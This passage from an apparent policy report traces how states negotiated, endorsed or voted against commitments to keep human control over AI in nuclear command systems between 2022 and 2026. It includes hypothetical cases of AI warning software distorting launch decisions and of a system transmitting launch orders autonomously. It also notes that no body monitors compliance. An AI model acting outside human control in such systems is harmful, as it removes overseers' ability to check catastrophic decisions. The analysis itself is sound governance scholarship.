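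American diplomats then spent months negotiating the wording with other governments. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, wanted states without nuclear weapons to accept the nuclear sentence too. "The more countries we can have adopt them, the better," she said of such norms, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. But the version the United States opened for endorsement in November 2023 had no nuclear sentence.

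One explanation, from Depp (2024) in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, is that many of the states were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may not want to sign rules for launching them. Jenkins's own explanation, quoted by Su and colleagues, was that consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Her explanation is more diplomatic, and both may be true.

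The declaration remained relevant to nuclear weapons after it lost the sentence. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and software that fuses intelligence and surveillance data. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. On that reading, the declaration covers the test case, since nothing in the text exempts nuclear forces.

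The declaration's ten measures are also more practical than the nuclear sentence that negotiators dropped from the February draft. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), AI systems should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout their lives. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. People who use an AI system or approve its use should be trained to understand its limits and resist automation bias. Negotiators added the clause on automation bias, one of the main dangers in a warning centre, after the February draft.

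The measures are only guidelines, and outsiders can see little of how a state applies them. Under the declaration, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the data and design methods behind a system, but Steene and Jenks stress that nobody outside the country's defence establishment gains access. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about their implementation. A state could test its warning software thoroughly, never mention it in public and still argue that it had followed the declaration in full.

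After the sentence on nuclear weapons was removed, 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023 and 58 by a year later, including Britain and France. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China was "notably absent", and Depp noted in March 2024 that India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined either.

The declaration also had more follow-up than the other texts. In March 2024 the State Department hosted a meeting with 161 participants from 60 countries, where the endorsing states planned three working groups. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair them, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

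### The sentence returns in Seoul

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action that restores the sentence on nuclear weapons (REAIM, 2024). Its fifth paragraph calls it "especially crucial" that humans stay involved in, and in control of, every action critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

The drafters added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That phrase addresses the objection Depp describes, because a state can now support human control without appearing to accept the weapons. It probably helped bring the sentence back, although states could also accept a summit document more easily because it did not require them to implement anything.

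The 2022 promise named the governments that would keep it, and the American draft at least said "States should", but the Blueprint stresses that human control is crucial without stating who has to maintain it. News reports made it sound firmer. GZERO Media, for example, described it as a non-binding agreement "promising to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control".

The Blueprint also says that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI, and it lists decision support for combat operations among the uses that deserve particular attention. Endorsing states commit to further discussions on testing and national oversight, but stress that none of this should hamper research and development.

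*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counted 61 supporting states out of more than 90 represented at the ministerial meeting. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reported that about 30 of the states present did not support the text. Four of the supporters were nuclear-armed: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan's support is the most notable because six months earlier Depp had found no Pakistani statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

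China did not endorse the Blueprint, although it had supported the Call to Action in 2023. In *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, Lee describes the earlier text as "modest" and cites officials who considered the Blueprint more action-oriented. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons may have been one of China's reasons, but much else in the text was also new.

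### Biden and Xi in Lima

The United States had for some time been asking China and Russia to promise human control over nuclear launch decisions. In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should agree. China had refused to make the promise, and Russia was reportedly reluctant even to discuss a shared one among the five nuclear-weapon states.

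On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Su and colleagues. It was the first time China had taken this position together with another nuclear-armed state. The two governments issued no joint document, and each published its own account of the meeting.

The two presidents set up no procedure for carrying out the statement, and Biden left office nine weeks later. Su and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it was not yet clear how the two countries would develop the commitment under Donald Trump, but they regard the statement as confirming China's position.

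### The General Assembly resolution of December 2024

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed the resolution, which drew on the outcome of the Seoul summit. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions.

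The resolution leaves out the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons. It refers more generally to human judgment and control over the use of force, and calls for compliance with international law and help for developing countries. It also contains less on safety than the Blueprint. Su and colleagues compared five texts on military AI and found nothing in the resolution on data governance or on monitoring how systems perform.

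In the resolution, the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others and to report to its next session. This kept military AI on the agenda of a body that includes all nine nuclear-armed states. But at the end of 2024, no text adopted by the UN's full membership contained a promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

### How much each wording covers

The table sets the texts side by side.

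| Text | Nuclear wording | Nuclear-armed states behind it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position paper, December 2021 | None | China | None |
| Working paper, July 2022 | A promise ("we will") of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | United States, United Kingdom, France | Offered to the review conference, which failed |
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | None | United States, United Kingdom, France and China among the supporters | Second summit |
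| US declaration, February 2023 draft | The 2022 sentence, but with "States should" | United States | Renegotiated |
| US declaration, November 2023 | None | United States, United Kingdom, France | Meeting and working groups in 2024 |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | The 2022 sentence, as something "especially crucial" | United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan | Third summit |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | United States, China | None set out |
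| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | None | Russia and North Korea voted against | Report by the secretary-general |

The longer sentence covers what informs the decision, the decision itself and its execution, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. An AI system that interprets radar data, ranks the leader's options or passes on the launch order is therefore compatible with the Lima statement, as long as a person makes the decision.

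The owner of the system in the test case therefore already complies with the Lima statement. Whether the estimate complies with the longer sentence is less clear. If the system sends its result straight to the leader without an officer examining it, the owner would struggle to show human control over an action that informs the decision. The owner has a much better case if a trained officer reviews each estimate and can hold it back.

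The difference is just as large after the decision. A leader in a crisis might switch on a system that will transmit launch orders by itself if the capital is destroyed. The government could argue that a human made the decision by switching the system on, which might satisfy the Lima statement. It would be much harder to argue that humans had kept control of "executing" the decision, because the machine would send the order at a moment no human had chosen.

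But the longer sentence has its own gap, because each government decides which actions are "critical". A government could claim that its leader relies mainly on older radars and that the AI estimate is only a supplement. The word "sovereign" also points to national discretion. Su and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states authorize nuclear use in different ways and disclose different amounts about the chain of command, which makes it harder to agree on a common definition of control.

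By the end of 2024, five of the nine nuclear-armed states had supported one of the two wordings. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had supported neither.

### What states promised at home

Several governments also made national commitments in these years. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the president's decisions to begin and to end nuclear use, with nearly the same wording as the working paper. A posture review is a statement of policy, which the next administration can replace.

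In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the formula into an instruction. A framework issued with a presidential memorandum on AI and national security barred government agencies from several uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The framework bound officials in a way that the posture review did not, and it covered the information that reaches the president. But a president can withdraw such an instruction without asking Congress.

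Two months later, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, through the defence authorization act for 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024. These safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Only Congress can repeal the provision, so it is more durable than the presidential framework. It is also narrower, because it covers how weapons function, how orders are validated and how decisions are executed, but not the warning data behind those decisions. It is worded as a statement of policy and carries no penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter bill from April 2023, which would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

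Pentagon Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, also binds officials. It generally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and the software in the test case cannot fire anything.

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems used. The promise is government policy, not statute. Its wording is closer to the Lima statement than to the 2022 working paper, because political control concerns who takes the decision rather than how information reaches that person.

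None of these national rules creates a duty towards another country. If an American agency broke the 2024 framework, the president could discipline its officials, but China would have no legal grounds to complain and would probably never learn of the breach.

### Overlapping texts and no monitoring body

The texts overlap because largely the same governments wrote them. The United States sponsored the 2022 working paper, drafted the Political Declaration and supported both REAIM documents. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits and then took the subject to the General Assembly. All five general texts on military AI that Su and colleagues compared call for dialogue among states, companies and researchers, and nearly all call for training military personnel. The Blueprint lists several parallel efforts and calls for them to be "synergistic and complementary".

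The overlap between these declarations is somewhat useful because a state that dislikes American leadership can support similar ideas through REAIM or the UN. It also lets governments choose which texts to support. China could support the Call to Action, stay out of the Political Declaration and the Blueprint, and agree on separate wording with Biden. No forum was responsible for reconciling the resulting commitments.

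None of the texts creates a body that monitors states. Several mention "monitoring", but in the sense that a state should watch how its own software performs. The REAIM summits have changing hosts and no permanent organization, and the working groups under the American declaration were for exchanging experience.

A monitoring body would also need an agreed definition of human control, which does not exist, and access to command systems, which no nuclear-armed state offers. Su and colleagues conclude that, because software is so hard to detect from outside, the level of access needed for verification is "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes". They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself limits how far nuclear-weapon states can share the data behind their nuclear systems.

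Governments also wanted non-binding texts. The United States opposes a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and prefers guidance on how existing law applies. As the note for the American Society of International Law explains, non-binding principles leave armed forces flexible and imply that existing law is adequate. An inspection body would have defeated both aims.

### The case for declarations

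The best argument for the declarations is that states can adopt them quickly. Software changes much faster than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have progressed. Those talks began informally in 2014, and by 2023 states still had not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. The American declaration, by contrast, went from first draft to 32 endorsements in less than nine months.

Declarations also give governments a shared vocabulary. Later texts repeat the 2022 sentence almost word for word, so anyone can see that the Lima statement leaves out "informing and executing", and diplomats can ask China why. Defence ministries can use terms such as automation bias to discuss failures without disclosing how a particular system works.

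Some supporters hope that binding rules will follow. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the American declaration "incredibly significant" and saw it as a practical path towards binding agreement, according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. Su and colleagues likewise expect formal commitments to follow shared practices. A General Assembly resolution followed the Seoul Blueprint in less than four months, but it omitted the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons.

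Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons object that declarations let governments avoid binding rules. That is a fair concern in Geneva, where many states want to negotiate a treaty. It is a weaker objection for nuclear command, because there were no treaty negotiations for a declaration to displace.

Depp raises the more serious objection that an agreement among states that already think alike is "simply writing down an existing norm" and changes little. The 2022 promise fits that description, since its sponsors said they were already keeping it. The clearest gains from three years of declarations are Pakistan's support for the Blueprint and China's statement in Lima, because neither government had taken such a position with others before.

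The gains depend on continued government support. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argued that the Blueprint would achieve little unless states committed resources to it. Support can also fade without formal withdrawal. For example, the United States is not among the endorsers of the 2026 summit's text listed in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

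## The General Assembly vote of December 2025 and the interests of the nuclear-armed states

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on the first General Assembly resolution to demand human control over nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, even though five of them had already supported human control in some form.

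### The text, paragraph by paragraph

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the background in nine preambular paragraphs and sets out its requests and decisions in four operative paragraphs.

The Assembly begins the preamble by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. It recalls the request, in a 1978 document, that all states consider ways of preventing nuclear war, and it sees an urgent need to reduce the risk of nuclear use in the meantime, though not as a substitute for disarmament. In the fourth paragraph, it notes that states are building AI into weapons and into the systems that support military operations.

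The fifth paragraph comes close to describing the test case, in which a leader deliberately launches because of a false estimate. The Assembly worries that AI in nuclear command and control could reduce human control, distort the information people use to make decisions and leave them less time to respond, leading to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". None of those three adjectives quite fits a deliberate launch, but the concern about distorted information does.

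The sixth paragraph lists technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions and intrusions, which could produce misleading output or "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). It is loosely drafted in that it places "automation biases" in training data and algorithms, although they normally arise in the people who use a machine.

Two paragraphs then take note of earlier promises. One quotes the Lima statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping and urges other states to make similar declarations. The other quotes the longer sentence from the 2022 working paper as the policy of France and the United Kingdom, without mentioning that the United States co-wrote it. The last preambular paragraph acknowledges that AI could help verify disarmament and make it more transparent.

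In operative paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. This is wider than both earlier wordings because it covers whole command systems, with or without AI, and not only the decision to use nuclear weapons or the actions critical to that decision. But the resolution does not define control or oversight, and paragraph 1 does not name the states that must maintain them.

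In paragraph 2, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies on AI in these systems. The policies should affirm and put into practice the principle that the systems will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly also asks these states to inform relevant forums of what they have done, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". If "nuclear-weapon States" has its usual meaning from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, paragraph 2 does not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

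In paragraph 3, the Assembly "stresses" the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control. The paragraph lists disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums as places to develop them, without specifying one or setting a deadline. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The state that owns the system in the test case could probably claim to satisfy paragraph 1, since officers run the system and the leader is free to disregard it. Paragraph 2 is more awkward for a state that has kept the system secret, but the government could publish a general statement about human control over all its nuclear systems without revealing this one.

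### Why "demands" creates no duty

The General Assembly has no power to bind states on their conduct, even when it uses "demands", which is about the strongest verb UN drafters use and also appears in binding Security Council resolutions. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, and Russia did not comply.

The resolution also does little to build customary law. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that earlier Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons did not establish a legal rule, partly because many states had opposed them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, since no nuclear-armed state supported it. The court's reasoning also gives those states a legal motive to vote against such texts, because a recorded objection makes it harder to argue later that they have accepted a new rule.

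### The roll call

None of the draft's 16 sponsors has nuclear weapons. Mexico submitted it together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, all of them parties to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly lists ten additional sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland.

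The draft went first to the First Committee, which approved it on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). In separate votes, the committee kept the paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, and the one that put the subject on the 2026 agenda by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. It did not vote separately on the demand for human control.

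When the full Assembly voted on 1 December, six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution and three abstained. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the only other votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a January 2026 RSIS analysis of the vote.

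On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which covers military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution continues a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2024. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it provides for three days of informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026, followed by a factual summary. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Only Russia and North Korea had voted against the previous year's resolution.

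The table shows how the nine nuclear-armed states voted on both texts and what each objected to in resolution 80/23.

| State | Resolution 80/23 (nuclear command) | Resolution 80/58 (military AI in general) | Stated objection to 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| United Kingdom | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Too little on AI's benefits |
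| France | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Too little on AI's benefits |
| Russia | Against | Against | Premature, undefined terms, a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| China | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Overemphasizes risk and touches on sensitive systems |
| India | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Needs more deliberation and should not stigmatize a technology |
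| Pakistan | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Too narrow, and ignores differences in what states disclose |
| Israel | Against | Against | None given |
| North Korea | Against | Against | None given |

Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan let a UN discussion of military AI go ahead but did not support resolution 80/23, which concerns nuclear command. Their reason for treating the two texts differently must be specific to nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both texts, so their votes against resolution 80/23 could also reflect a wider dislike of UN work on military AI.

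### What these governments want from AI

Governments give their official reasons in their explanations of vote, but analysts also look at what each country might gain from AI in its nuclear forces. The European Leadership Network (2025), a research organization in London, identifies three motives that the five nuclear-weapon states share: their nuclear infrastructure is ageing, they want the benefits of new technology, and they fear falling behind their adversaries.

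Alice Saltini, a researcher at the network, compared what American, Chinese and Russian sources say about these uses. Her comparison appears in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, a research institute in New Delhi. American sources stress better warning and attack assessment, and advanced decision support. Chinese sources stress strategic early warning and command decisions, although some Chinese experts worry about relying too heavily on AI. Russian sources describe AI as useful for detecting threats quickly and planning retaliation. All three countries are therefore interested in the kind of system in the test case.

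These interests do not by themselves explain the votes, because resolution 80/23 does not ban any of these uses. A government that wants faster warning software could install it and still comply, as long as people remained in control. The resolution would hinder such plans only if it led to stricter rules later. The Observer Research Foundation concludes that the major nuclear-armed states opposed the text to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. RSIS infers that they wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct.

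### The United States

The United States explained its vote jointly with Britain and France. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments objected only that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They also repeated their 2022 promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The second Trump administration had not published its own nuclear posture review, but the joint statement shows that it still endorsed the promise in October 2025.

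The American delegation was much blunter about the general resolution on military AI. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, quote its warning against "a global governance regime" that would bring a critical technology and American "warfighters" under central control. The delegation also called attempts to determine the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees both American votes as consistent with Donald Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. Klare also sees in the American position technology executives' argument that even mild international controls would hold back their work.

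Klare's interpretation is convincing for resolution 80/58. The United States voted for the previous year's version under Biden and changed its position after Trump took office. The interpretation is weaker for resolution 80/23, which was new and so had no earlier American vote for comparison. Britain and France also opposed it, although they did not share the American objection to the general text.

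The United States had another, more mundane reason to dislike Mexico's draft resolution, which added a new item to the following year's agenda. In a national statement on 3 November, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the US delegation asked other states to bring their annual nuclear resolutions to a vote only every two or three years. It denied that disarmament was suffering from a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements, and instead blamed China's rapid build-up and Russia's new weapons. Expense was probably not a motive, because Mexico had assured the committee that the draft had no budgetary implications and created no new mechanism.

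### Britain and France

The joint objection about AI's benefits is accurate but limited. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and for reducing risk in support of disarmament. It does not mention that better software might recognize a false alarm or help a leader decide with more time to spare.

But other governments that made the same complaint voted for the draft or abstained. Australia wanted more balance and a reference to AI's opportunities, yet it supported the draft because it sent "an important demand signal" for human control, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour, though it thought the text should have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. The lack of balance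 may explain why Britain and France disliked the text, but it hardly required them to vote against it.

In Britain's case, secrecy probably mattered more. The UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* reports a defence minister's answer to a parliamentary question about AI in nuclear command. The minister, Lord Coaker, confirmed that research was under way and that only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons, but declined to say more, citing a "long-standing policy" against discussing details of nuclear command and control. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy had already publicly affirmed human political control, so Britain could claim to have met part of paragraph 2. Telling UN forums how it puts that principle into practice would have been much harder.

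France gave no separate explanation of its vote on this draft, so there is less evidence of its motives. In its 2022 promise, which the joint statement repeated, France referred to "sovereign decisions". Judging by the word "sovereign", it may well resist a demand from other states, but it did not make that argument itself.

Britain and France were both willing to disagree with the United States on other nuclear questions in the same session, so loyalty to Washington does not explain either country's vote well. Britain announced that it would vote for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, and only the United States opposed that resolution. France voted for a new UN group of experts on verifying disarmament, and the United States voted against it.

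### Russia

Russia explained its opposition more fully than any other opponent and urged other states to vote against the draft too. Its delegate argued that separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider balance between nuclear powers was counterproductive, and that talks on such sensitive matters should take place primarily among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments do not agree on what artificial intelligence or human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

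The point about definitions is sound. Su and colleagues found the same gap, and Switzerland, which supported the resolution, complained that the text did not address the specific features of human control over nuclear weapons. But paragraph 3 calls on states to develop common understandings, so a government concerned mainly about the lack of definitions could have welcomed it, or at least abstained.

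Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is also doubtful. In 2024 it was reportedly reluctant even to discuss a joint promise of human control with the other four nuclear-weapon states. It used a similar argument about timing against the group of experts on verification, objecting to any work that was not part of negotiations on a specific agreement. These positions suggest that Russia wants to avoid commitments on its nuclear systems in any forum. It had endorsed neither of the earlier wordings, so its vote against the resolution did not contradict any promise it had made.

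### China

China abstained on the draft as a whole and in both separate votes, but its explanation was friendlier. It found "commendable elements" in the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks, and described its own approach to military AI as centred on people. It objected that some paragraphs put too much emphasis on the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive issues such as nuclear command and control. It also said the draft failed to address the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states".

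Later in November 2025, China published a white paper on arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the white paper says it is essential that people "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". When the full Assembly voted in December, China again abstained on the resolution, although it demanded the same principle.

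Secrecy is the most plausible reason, and China came close to saying so. Besides calling command systems sensitive, it criticized a separate Japanese resolution in the same debate for trying to make nuclear transparency a uniform standard. China argued that states differ in the size of their forces and in their security situation, and that each should decide what to disclose on a voluntary basis. Paragraph 2 of Mexico's resolution is also voluntary, but it asks every nuclear-weapon state to publish the same kind of policy.

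China may have abstained instead of voting against because the resolution quotes the Lima statement with approval, and a vote against would have looked like a retreat from that statement. The United States faced the same difficulty and voted against anyway, but the president who made the statement with Xi had left office.

### India and Pakistan

India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. Like the Lima statement, this assurance covers only the decision itself. India accepted that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions", but said the subject was too complex and the concepts too poorly understood for this resolution. It also argued that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology.

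The Observer Research Foundation attributes India's caution to its position between two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan. India clashed with China in the Galwan Valley in 2020 and fought a four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025. The institute sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control and the country's defence AI industry is young. But it advises India to stay flexible and modernize its command systems as rivals change theirs. On this account, India abstained to keep the option of automating later.

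India and Pakistan are also so close that a missile fired from either could reach the other within minutes, which gives both reason to want faster assessment of warnings. Neither mentioned this when explaining its abstention. The resolution would have allowed them to speed up their warning systems, so short warning times could explain the abstentions only if both countries also feared that stricter rules would follow.

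Pakistan's votes reveal more than those of the other eight nuclear-armed states because it voted differently on separate parts of the text. It abstained on the whole draft but voted for the paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses and for returning to the subject in 2026. It also told the committee that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the United States and China, then, Pakistan did not object to the text's emphasis on risk, and it wanted the UN discussion to continue.

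Pakistan made two objections that are in tension with each other. It thought the draft too narrow, because AI-enabled decision support and fully autonomous systems outside nuclear command could also cause escalation in a region with nuclear weapons. This objection fits Pakistan's situation, since India has larger conventional forces and could use AI to find and strike Pakistani weapons without any change to nuclear command. Pakistan also complained that the draft overlooked differences in what states publish about their command systems, which seems to concern paragraph 2. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Pakistan had endorsed the longer sentence on human control, which did not ask states to publish anything.

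### Israel and North Korea

Neither Israel nor North Korea explained its vote on the draft, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Both spoke about other nuclear resolutions, so they chose not to explain their votes on this one.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a vote for human control over nuclear command systems would have invited questions about its own. But Israel also opposed the general resolution on military AI, so nuclear secrecy may not be the only reason for its vote.

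During the same debate, North Korea told the committee that no resolution should question or discuss its nuclear status. It was objecting to other drafts, which called on it to give up its weapons. Mexico's draft does not single out North Korea and, if anything, accepts that nuclear arsenals will exist for some time. North Korea's vote is therefore weak evidence of its views on human control.

### The sponsors and their supporters

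States without nuclear weapons have an interest in the subject because they could suffer the consequences of a mistaken launch and have no say in the systems that might cause it. Mexico argued that many groups and governments had raised the danger in disarmament meetings and that the Assembly needed to begin dealing with it. RSIS interprets the large vote in favour as an attempt by these states to shape rules in a field that the nuclear-armed states dominate.

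Many of the supporters also want to abolish nuclear weapons, and they took care that the resolution did not appear to accept such weapons. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in all three operative paragraphs on human control. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had supported the text "not as a license for any use or threat of use" of these weapons. The Seoul summit had addressed the same concern similarly.

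The sponsors made concessions. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced during the consultations, in order to widen support. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had declined to support it anyway. Mexico also avoided a common objection by leaving out any reference to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In their joint statement, Britain, France and the United States cited that treaty in objecting to four other drafts, but not to this one.

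Support was broad but not uniform. Iran praised the initiative and voted for it, as did Australia, an American ally that rarely agrees with Iran in these debates. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses because the paragraph mixed general computer problems with AI-specific ones and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Bjertén and Varella note that some states under the protection of nuclear-armed allies abstained on the resolution or opposed it.

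### Why states that promised human control did not vote for it

Five nuclear-armed states had already endorsed a statement on human control before the General Assembly voted in December 2025 on a resolution demanding such control. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against the resolution, and China and Pakistan abstained.

The record does not support the cynical explanation that these governments never meant their promises to keep human control. Britain, France and the United States repeated theirs while explaining why they had opposed the draft, China published the principle again between the two votes, and Pakistan restated it in the committee. Promises are easy to repeat, and nobody outside these governments can check whether they keep them. But a government that wanted to abandon human control would have had no reason to reaffirm it at that moment.

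They seem to have objected at least partly to the demand itself, and not only to the text around it, or at least nobody wanted to be seen voting for it. Reaching Critical Will lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia among the states that requested votes on the draft or parts of it. Any of them could have asked for a separate vote on the demand in paragraph 1, supported it, and then opposed the resolution as a whole, but none did. Governments often voted this way in the same session, as Pakistan's votes show.

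The explanation that fits the most evidence is that these states are willing to promise human control themselves but not to accept it as a standard set by others. Their own texts left them free to decide which actions are critical and how much to disclose. Mexico's resolution would have limited that freedom politically, though not legally. Paragraph 1 covers entire command systems, paragraph 2 asks states to publish their policies and information about how they work, and paragraph 3 gives other states a part in defining the terms. China and Pakistan objected directly to the draft's treatment of command systems or disclosure, and Britain has a standing policy of not discussing such details.

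Statements at the same session give some support to the legal side of this explanation. Britain, France and the United States repeated that the treaty banning nuclear weapons does not contribute to customary international law, and Pakistan and Israel made the same point. These governments pay close attention to whether UN texts might create rules for them. But none of them raised customary law in connection with the AI resolution, so RSIS's view that they were guarding against new norms remains an inference.

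This explanation fits the United States less well than the others. The United States also rejected the general resolution on military AI, which asked for little more than discussion, and given its stated fear of global governance, it would have opposed Mexico's text even without the paragraphs on nuclear disclosure. For Britain and France, the contrast between their positions on the two texts makes nuclear secrecy and control over their own rules much more likely motives. There is no public record of what they asked Mexico to change during the consultations, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have supported a narrower text.

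## Negotiations in 2026

Governments had several chances in 2026 to build on the General Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command systems. Military AI was on the agenda of a summit in Spain, two sets of talks in Geneva and the General Assembly's autumn session in New York. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference came closest to a result on nuclear weapons. Its drafts called for human control until the day before it ended, when the conference president removed the wording. The conference then failed over other matters, chiefly Iran.

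### The A Coruña summit in February

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its declaration, compared with 61 supporters in Seoul in 2024. Britain and France were among the 35. China did not endorse the declaration, just as it had not endorsed the Seoul text. Neither did the United States, which had supported both earlier summit texts.

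The declaration's principles concern military AI in general. Under them, humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and governments should have clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Governments should also share information about national oversight, as far as national security allows. The state in the test case could follow all these principles without telling anyone that its warning system exists.

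In a July speech, the Arms Control Association said that the summits lack American, Russian and Chinese support, and that their agenda is too wide, ranging from AI safety and innovation to autonomous weapons, for them to do much about nuclear weapons. The criticism of the agenda is fair, but the agenda's breadth does not explain the fall in support, since the Seoul summit had a similarly wide one.

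### New assurances from Washington and Moscow

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April. Governments report to these conferences on how they carry out the treaty, and in 2026 both the American and the Russian reports dealt with human control.

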